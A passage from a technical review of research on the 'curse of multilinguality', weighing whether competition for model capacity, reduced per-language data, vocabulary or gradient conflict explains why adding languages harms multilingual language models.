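| Conneau and colleagues | 7 to 100 | Probably reduced | Gain up to 15 languages, then a decline |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 to 11 | Constant | Low-resource languages gain, high-resource ones lose |
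| Longpre and colleagues, main comparison | 1 to 50 | Reduced | Loss rises, but less in larger models |
| Foroutan and colleagues, English | 25 to 400 | Constant | No change with natural sampling, slight decline with smoothed |
| Rahbar | 1 to 12 | Same data, fewer passes | Decline after two languages on average |
| *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* | 4 and more | Constant | Decline, which a larger model reverses |

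The curse appears when adding new languages reduces the training data for existing ones, although any model would get worse with less data. It also appears when a language's data stays constant, if the model is small and that language already has plenty of text. It is weak or absent in models with a billion parameters or more if each language keeps its data and the new languages add little text. Low-resource languages usually benefit from the first few languages added.

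*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) also describes the curse as mainly a problem for small models, but it relies on Chang's and Foroutan's studies, so it is not independent support. Some independent evidence comes from *English is Not All You Need* (2026), which took pretrained Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models and trained them further on mathematical reasoning and function calling in varying numbers of languages. Adding languages generally helped or made no difference. The only clear decline was in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) on function calling, and it began after four languages for high-resource languages and five for low-resource ones.

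*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a perfect multilingual representation, the capacity of the space in principle needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 200 would then take no more extra capacity than going from 50 to 100. But the proof doesn't show that training finds such a representation, and the paper reports a decline in real models that depends on data, computation and the method of evaluation.

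No study here varies the number of languages and the amount of text in them separately across a wide range of model sizes. A simple experiment would train every model on 10 billion tokens of French and 50 billion tokens of other text, drawn from 5, 50 or 200 languages. Repeating this with 200 billion tokens of other text, in models of 100 million to 10 billion parameters, would show whether the number of other languages or the amount of text in them affects performance in French more.

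## Does competition for capacity explain the curse?

The usual explanation of the curse is capacity competition, the hypothesis that languages harm one another because they need the same limited parameters. The evidence supports it best for small models trained on a lot of text. But most experiments that seem to confirm it also change something besides capacity, and part of the harm seems to come from how models are trained rather than from their size.

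### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, the harm should shrink as models get larger while the training text stays the same. It should also shrink when each language gets some private parameters, even if the total number doesn't change, because training on other languages can no longer overwrite them. The harm should be worst between languages that need the same units for different purposes.

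Several other causes could produce the same decline, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What should remove the harm |
|---|---|
| Too few parameters | A larger model |
| Fewer tokens per language | Keeping each language's tokens constant |
| Poor vocabulary coverage | A larger vocabulary, or one for each language |
| Conflicting gradients | A better training method, with no change in size |
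| Unbalanced sampling | Different shares of the training text |

These remedies overlap. For instance, a larger model may also learn more from each token and so cope better with less text in each language.

Conflicting gradients are especially hard to tell apart from a shortage of parameters. Suppose a model has just two weights, and the losses for two languages are

$$L_{\text{French}}=(w_1-1)^2,\qquad L_{\text{English}}=(-0.8\,w_1+0.6\,w_2-1)^2$$

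When both weights are zero, the gradients are (−2, 0) for French and (1.6, −1.2) for English. Their cosine similarity is −0.8, so a step that helps French hurts English. Yet $w_1=1$ and $w_2=3$ bring both losses to zero. If we remove $w_2$, the model becomes too small, because French needs $w_1=1$ and English needs $w_1=-1.25$. A measured gradient conflict therefore shows that languages are interfering with each other at that moment, but not that the model lacks the capacity for them.

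### Translation models of four sizes

For translation, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, varied the number of languages and the amount of text separately. They measured interference by comparing the loss of a multilingual model with that of a model trained on one language pair:

$$I=\frac{L_{\text{bilingual}}-L_{\text{multilingual}}}{L_{\text{bilingual}}}$$

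If the losses are 2.0 and 2.1, the result is −0.05, which means the other languages raised the loss by 5%. A positive value means they lowered it.

The models learned to translate English into Spanish from 15.2 million sentence pairs, alongside another 15.2 million pairs in one, four or 14 other languages. Spreading the other text over more languages did not hurt translation into Spanish, and it helped slightly when there were only 118,000 Spanish pairs. The amount of other text mattered much more than the number of languages. When Spanish made up a fifth of 75 million pairs, interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters. It disappeared at 176 million parameters, and at 704 million the other languages clearly helped.

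Model size relative to the amount of data also seemed to matter more than model size alone. With 15.2 million Spanish pairs, the 176-million-parameter model responded to added text much as the 44-million-parameter model did with 3.8 million. We would expect this if the languages were competing for capacity.

However, training lasted up to 100,000 steps regardless of the mixture, so models given more text in other languages also saw each Spanish sentence less often. Reduced exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model improved under the same conditions, but it may have hurt the small models more.

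Shaham and colleagues also found that some reported interference may come from poor sampling. Translation researchers often set a sampling temperature $T$, the inverse of the exponent $\alpha$ in XLM-R's sampling formula. Czech has 332 times as many sentence pairs as Gujarati in this dataset, but at the common setting of $T=5$, it appears in training only 3.2 times as often. In the two larger models, temperatures of 1 or 2 were often better for both high- and low-resource languages. In the two smaller ones, raising the temperature up to about 4 helped low-resource languages but hurt high-resource ones. Better sampling therefore removes some of the harm in a large model, but in a small one it mostly shifts the harm from one group of languages to another.

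Longpre and colleagues also found a smaller penalty in larger language models, but adding languages in that comparison left less text for each.

### Monolingual models against bilingual ones

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, looked for harm in the simplest case, a model trained on two languages. They trained eight-layer encoders on Wikipedia text, either in one language other than English or in that language and English. They then trained each encoder further on labelled examples in the non-English language and tested it on recognising names, labelling parts of speech and answering questions.

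The monolingual model did better in Arabic, French, Russian, Hindi and Telugu on every task available for each language. The bilingual model did better only in Swahili. Interference can therefore hurt low-resource languages too. In Telugu, which had only 0.3 million sentences of training text, adding English lowered the score for recognising names from 82.1 to 76.2.

Wang and colleagues gave each language its own copy of some layers to see whether separate parameters would help. Adapters are small extra layers inserted into the network. The table shows average F1 scores. The last column gives scores for a transfer test, in which the model learns to recognise names from English examples only and is then tested on the other language.

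| Model | Names | Parts of speech | Questions | Names, transfer from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 | – |
| Bilingual, everything shared | 84.7 | 88.4 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Separate feed-forward blocks | 86.5 | 90.5 | 60.9 | 13.8 |
| Separate attention blocks | 84.8 | 89.6 | 59.4 | 16.7 |
| Separate adapters | 85.0 | 89.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
| One set of adapters for both | 84.8 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
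| Separate adapters, trained for sharing | 86.1 | 90.3 | 61.4 | 61.5 |

Separate feed-forward blocks closed between 68% and 82% of the gap to the monolingual models. The bilingual models had two other disadvantages. They saw less of each language because they trained for the same number of steps as the monolingual models, and their two languages shared a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Separate blocks change neither of these, so a shortage of exposure or vocabulary is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

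But the separate blocks also made the model larger. A fair control would double the width of a shared feed-forward block, and the study doesn't include one. Size may also explain why separate feed-forward blocks helped more than separate attention blocks, since a feed-forward block in this architecture has about twice as many weights as an attention block.

The last row of the table is harder to explain by capacity. Ordinary adapters are trained only to improve predictions in their own language. In the modified method, Wang and colleagues first calculate how one training step on Arabic, for example, would change the shared weights. They then adjust the Arabic adapters so that the changed weights do better on held-out text in both languages. The resulting model closed 63% to 82% of the gap, compared with 14% to 40% for the model with ordinary adapters, although the two have the same number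 of parameters. The comparison isn't perfectly equal, because the modified updates take more computation and use text in both languages, but the method still removed much of the harm without a larger model.

This fits their measurements of gradient conflict. Early in training, the gradients for English had a negative cosine similarity with those for Arabic and French, while the gradients for two batches of English agreed. The conflict with Arabic was stronger than with French. These measurements alone show only a correlation, and the two-weight example shows that such a conflict need not last, but together with the adapter result they make training a plausible cause.

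Two other results are hard to explain by a shortage of capacity alone. When Wang and colleagues cut the Russian text from 13.1 million sentences to 100,000, the English score for recognising names hardly changed (75.8 and 75.9). A language with so much less text should need less capacity, unless most of what it needs goes to the basics of a new vocabulary and script. Adding Marathi to the English–Hindi model and Kannada to the English–Telugu model changed the Hindi and Telugu scores by at most half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that similar languages cannot relieve interference, but it also shows that a third language did almost no further harm.

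### A module for each language

Private layers seem most useful when they are small. In the bilingual experiment, separate feed-forward or attention blocks nearly eliminated transfer from English, while separate adapters left it almost intact. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues built X-MOD on this principle in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022). All languages share the attention and feed-forward blocks, but each has its own small module in every layer. The shared part has 270 million parameters, and each language's modules total 7 million.

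For transfer, the shared weights are trained on English examples while the English modules stay fixed, and then the target language's modules are swapped in. The shared weights therefore have to learn the task in a form that works with fixed modules, which may be why transfer still works after the swap.

X-MOD was trained on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages and compared with a shared model, in which all languages used the same module. Both used one fixed vocabulary. In one set of runs, training was extended as languages were added, so that each of the original 13 kept the same number of examples. The shared model still got worse, which rules out reduced exposure as the only cause. X-MOD held steady or improved slightly. With 60 languages, X-MOD scored 62.8 on recognising names, compared with 58.8 for the shared model. On XNLI, the scores were 73.5% for X-MOD and 72.5% for the shared model.

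These results come close to confirming that private parameters relieve the curse, but the two models differ greatly in total size. With 60 languages, X-MOD has about 690 million parameters and the shared model has 277 million. Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because each input passes through only one language's module, so both models take the same compute to run. That is fair for someone choosing a model to run, but testing capacity competition would require a version of X-MOD with 277 million parameters in all, perhaps 60 modules of 2 million and a shared part of 157 million.

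Even that version might not settle the question. In principle, a fully shared model could learn to reserve some of its weights for each language. If private modules helped at equal total size, this would suggest that ordinary training does not produce such a division, which would support both the capacity and the gradient explanations.

A comparison with adapters shows that the number of parameters isn't all that matters. Pfeiffer and colleagues also trained a fully shared model for 100,000 steps, then added adapters for each language and trained these for another 25,000. The adapters did not remove the curse, and performance closely followed that of the underlying shared model. To remove it, language-specific parameters apparently have to be present while the shared weights are being trained.

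With only 13 languages and 125,000 training steps, the shared model did slightly better than X-MOD, probably because each X-MOD module learns only from its own language's text. Doubling the training time put X-MOD ahead in English and almost closed the gap in the other languages.

### A separate model for each pair of languages

In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) went further and trained separate copies of a whole model. They continued training the 1.7-billion-parameter version of XGLM on 16 languages, using one, four, eight or 16 copies. Each copy, called an expert, trained on its own group of languages, and the total number of training tokens was the same in every case.

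The best arrangement was eight experts, each trained on two similar languages. With 10.5 billion training tokens, their average perplexity was 12.19, compared with 12.97 for a single model trained on all the languages. The eight experts have 13.6 billion parameters in total, so this is another comparison between systems with equal computation but different total sizes.

The amount of training data in each language may also have contributed to the improvement, because every expert received an equal share of the training tokens. If the single model saw less Hindi than the Hindi expert did, some of the drop in Hindi perplexity, from 14.28 to 11.25, comes from training on more Hindi text. English perplexity barely changed, from 12.88 to 12.78.

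With 16 experts, each language had 1.7 billion parameters to itself, but perplexity was worse than with eight experts for every language except Swahili, which had shared an expert with Vietnamese, a distant language. For some languages, it was even worse than with the single shared model. If competition were the main effect at this size, each language should have done best alone. For 15 of the 16 languages, sharing with a similar language helped more than competition hurt.

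Separate experts also make it easier to add languages. Blevins and colleagues added Azerbaijani by training a copy of the Turkish expert on both languages. The copy's perplexity in Azerbaijani was 32.7, compared with 65.7 for a single model trained on four new languages and four related ones (lower is better). The other experts stay unchanged, so their performance cannot degrade, but the total size grows again.

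### Which languages harm each other?

Competition should be worst between languages whose training pushes the same units in different directions. To find these pairs, *Interference Matrix* (Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues, 2025) trained a small encoder on every pair of 83 languages, about 3,400 models, and one on each language alone. Each language had a million sentences, and the encoders had only two layers so that any interference would be easier to see.

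Adding a second language raised the loss in every case but one, where adding Croatian slightly lowered the loss on Bosnian. But the paper gives a single training length, 10,000 steps, for all models. If the batches were also the same size, each bilingual model was trained on half as much text in each language as a monolingual model, which would raise the loss in nearly every case even without competition for capacity.

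The differences between partner languages are more informative, because every bilingual model lost the same amount of exposure. Languages with the same script interfered less with each other, while belonging to the same family had no clear effect. The harm was also asymmetric. Welsh, for example, did little damage to other languages but suffered from having a partner. Languages that are low-resource in general both suffered and caused more harm, although they had as many sentences as the rest. Alastruey and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality text.

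Shared tokens could explain even the script effect, without competition for neurons. Two languages in the Latin alphabet share many tokens, so training on one also trains some of the token vectors that the other uses. A language trained alongside one in a different script doesn't get this benefit.

To check whether the scores predict harm in a larger model, Alastruey and colleagues trained 24-layer encoders on three languages, each alone and with different partner languages. The table shows how accurately the encoders classified the topic of users' requests.

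| Language | Alone (%) | Partners with low interference (%) | Partners with high interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 49.2 | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Burmese | 56.7 | 54.8 | 54.0 |
| Dutch | 48.0 | 40.7 | 40.0 |

The matrix predicted the order correctly each time. But Dutch lost 7.3 points with low-interference partners and only 0.7 more with high-interference ones. Most of its loss did not depend on the partner language, so a general cause such as reduced exposure or limited model size is more likely than interference between particular languages.

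Longpre and colleagues use a measure that accounts for how much target-language text a model trains on. They count how many tokens a bilingual model needs to match a monolingual one trained on 42 billion tokens. The score is zero if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as many tokens in total, and so the same amount of target-language text, and negative if it needs more. In models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the bilingual models needed about 12% and 20% more target-language text.

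Some harm therefore remains at 2 billion parameters, whereas the translation models already benefited from other languages at 704 million. The ratio of parameters to training data may explain the difference. The Spanish side of 15.2 million sentence pairs is probably around half a billion tokens, far fewer than 42 billion, so the translation models had many more parameters per token.

The two matrices match on script but differ in some other ways. In Longpre and colleagues' results, language family also mattered, and if one language helped another, the benefit was usually mutual. However, they measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 scores from other training signals, which may have smoothed out some differences.

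How similar two languages are overall is a poor guide to whether they need the same units for different purposes. French and English benefit from sharing an alphabet, but the token *pain* means "bread" in French and "suffering" in English. Shaham and colleagues found that similarity made little difference once a language had plenty of text. In his study of lexical normalisation, Rahbar found no reliable link between a language's distance from the others and the number of partner languages that worked best for it.

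The direction of translation is a better clue. Shaham and colleagues found much less interference when models translated into English than out of it. A model that translates into many languages has to turn similar meanings into different words, which is where we would expect opposing demands on the same units. Wang and colleagues found that two languages relied on more similar weights in the lower layers of their encoders than in the upper ones, and in attention than in feed-forward blocks. This matches the concentration of language-specific neurons in late feed-forward blocks. But translation into English gives the output side of the model far more training in a single language, which could reduce interference on its own.

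### Ambiguous words

In *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, Trott and Rivière (2026) tried to identify capacity limits inside trained models. They tested how well 24 encoders (ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual) separate the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each of 1,484 sentence pairs, they compared the distance between a model's two vectors for the word with people's ratings of how related the two uses were.

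The multilingual models matched the ratings less well, even after allowing for model size. The estimated penalty was 0.16 in $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's ratings that the distances explain. Trott and Rivière then measured three possible limits:

- **Isotropy**, which is how evenly a model's vectors spread out in all directions, was lower in the multilingual models.
- **Attention** from the ambiguous word to the word that clarifies it was lower in Spanish but not in English.
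- **Token splitting** was more common, with multilingual models cutting both words into more pieces.

When the regression included all three measures, adding whether a model was multilingual no longer improved the fit, so the three measures statistically account for the penalty.

The three measures do not show that limited capacity caused the multilingual penalty. In the combined regression, more attention to the clarifying word went with *worse* performance, so the lower attention in multilingual models would predict better scores. Token splitting is a limit of the vocabulary and could harm even a model with spare neurons. It could also cause the changes in the other two measures, as Trott and Rivière acknowledge. With only four multilingual models, the regression is unlikely to separate these possibilities. A more direct test would retrain a multilingual model with a tokenizer that keeps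 the ambiguous words whole and measure how much of the penalty remains.

### Would a hundred languages fill the model?

It is tempting to test capacity competition by counting neurons. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, Tang and colleagues assigned an average of about 5,600 neurons to each of the six languages other than English. If 100 languages each needed a separate set of this size, they would take up

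$$\frac{100\times 5{,}615}{2{,}290{,}000}\approx 25\%$$

of the model's neurons. That seems to leave plenty of room, but the result follows from LAPE's 1% cut-off. If the counts grew in proportion to the cut-off, the same calculation would give very different answers.

| Cut-off | Neurons per language | Share of the model for 100 separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 560 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5,600 | 25% |
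| 5% | 28,100 | 123% |

The model has ample room at one cut-off and is overfull at another, although nothing about it has changed.

Running LAPE on 100 languages wouldn't help either, because it would still select 1% of neurons, or about 22,900. If each belonged to 1.5 languages on average, as in the original study, there would be about 340 per language instead of 5,600. This drop would come entirely from dividing a fixed number of neurons among more languages, even though it would look as if the languages had crowded each other out. The French count in Llama 3.1 8B has already dropped this way on a smaller scale, with 21 languages instead of seven.

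Other studies have the same limitation; Namazifard and Galke, for example, also fixed the total at 1%. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports very high counts for Quechua, Swahili and Tamil in some models, which also suggests that a high count doesn't mean a model knows a language well.

The sets also aren't separate. Gurgurov and colleagues found that sets for related languages overlap, so 100 languages would need fewer neurons than the sum of their counts. But a language also depends on neurons outside its set, and because of superposition, a model doesn't use up its capacity one neuron at a time.

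### Scarcity can also bring languages together

A useful test would be to add languages to a model and measure both the loss in each language and how specialised the model's neurons are. No published study appears to do this. Riemenschneider and Frank tracked the overlap between languages' neurons during training, but their set of languages stayed the same. Pfeiffer and colleagues added languages and measured performance, but did not look at neurons. They have released their code and models, so one could measure how specialised the neurons are in their fully shared models with 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, comparing the same 13 languages each time.

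The results would still be hard to interpret, because a shortage of capacity can make languages compete, but it can also favor sharing, which reduces competition. Suppose a model needs 400 units of capacity for general knowledge and another 100 for the vocabulary and grammar of each language. If it stores a separate copy of the general knowledge for each language, each language takes 500 units, and a model with 10,000 units has room for 20 languages. If it stores the general knowledge once, it has room for 96. Competition then returns only when vocabulary and grammar fill the remaining space.

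Dufter and Schütze's experiment with English and an artificial copy of it supports the first half of this account, since the small model shared more than the large one. A low number of language-specific neurons might therefore mean that a model is crowded, or that it shares efficiently enough to avoid crowding. A high number might mean that it has spare capacity, or that it has not learned what its languages have in common.

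Changes in specialisation are just as ambiguous. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to align its answers in other languages with its English ones, fewer neurons were active for only one language and more were shared by several or all languages. The training was meant to improve the model's performance in the other languages, and it left the number of parameters unchanged. The same shift would look like evidence of crowding in a model that was getting worse as developers added languages.
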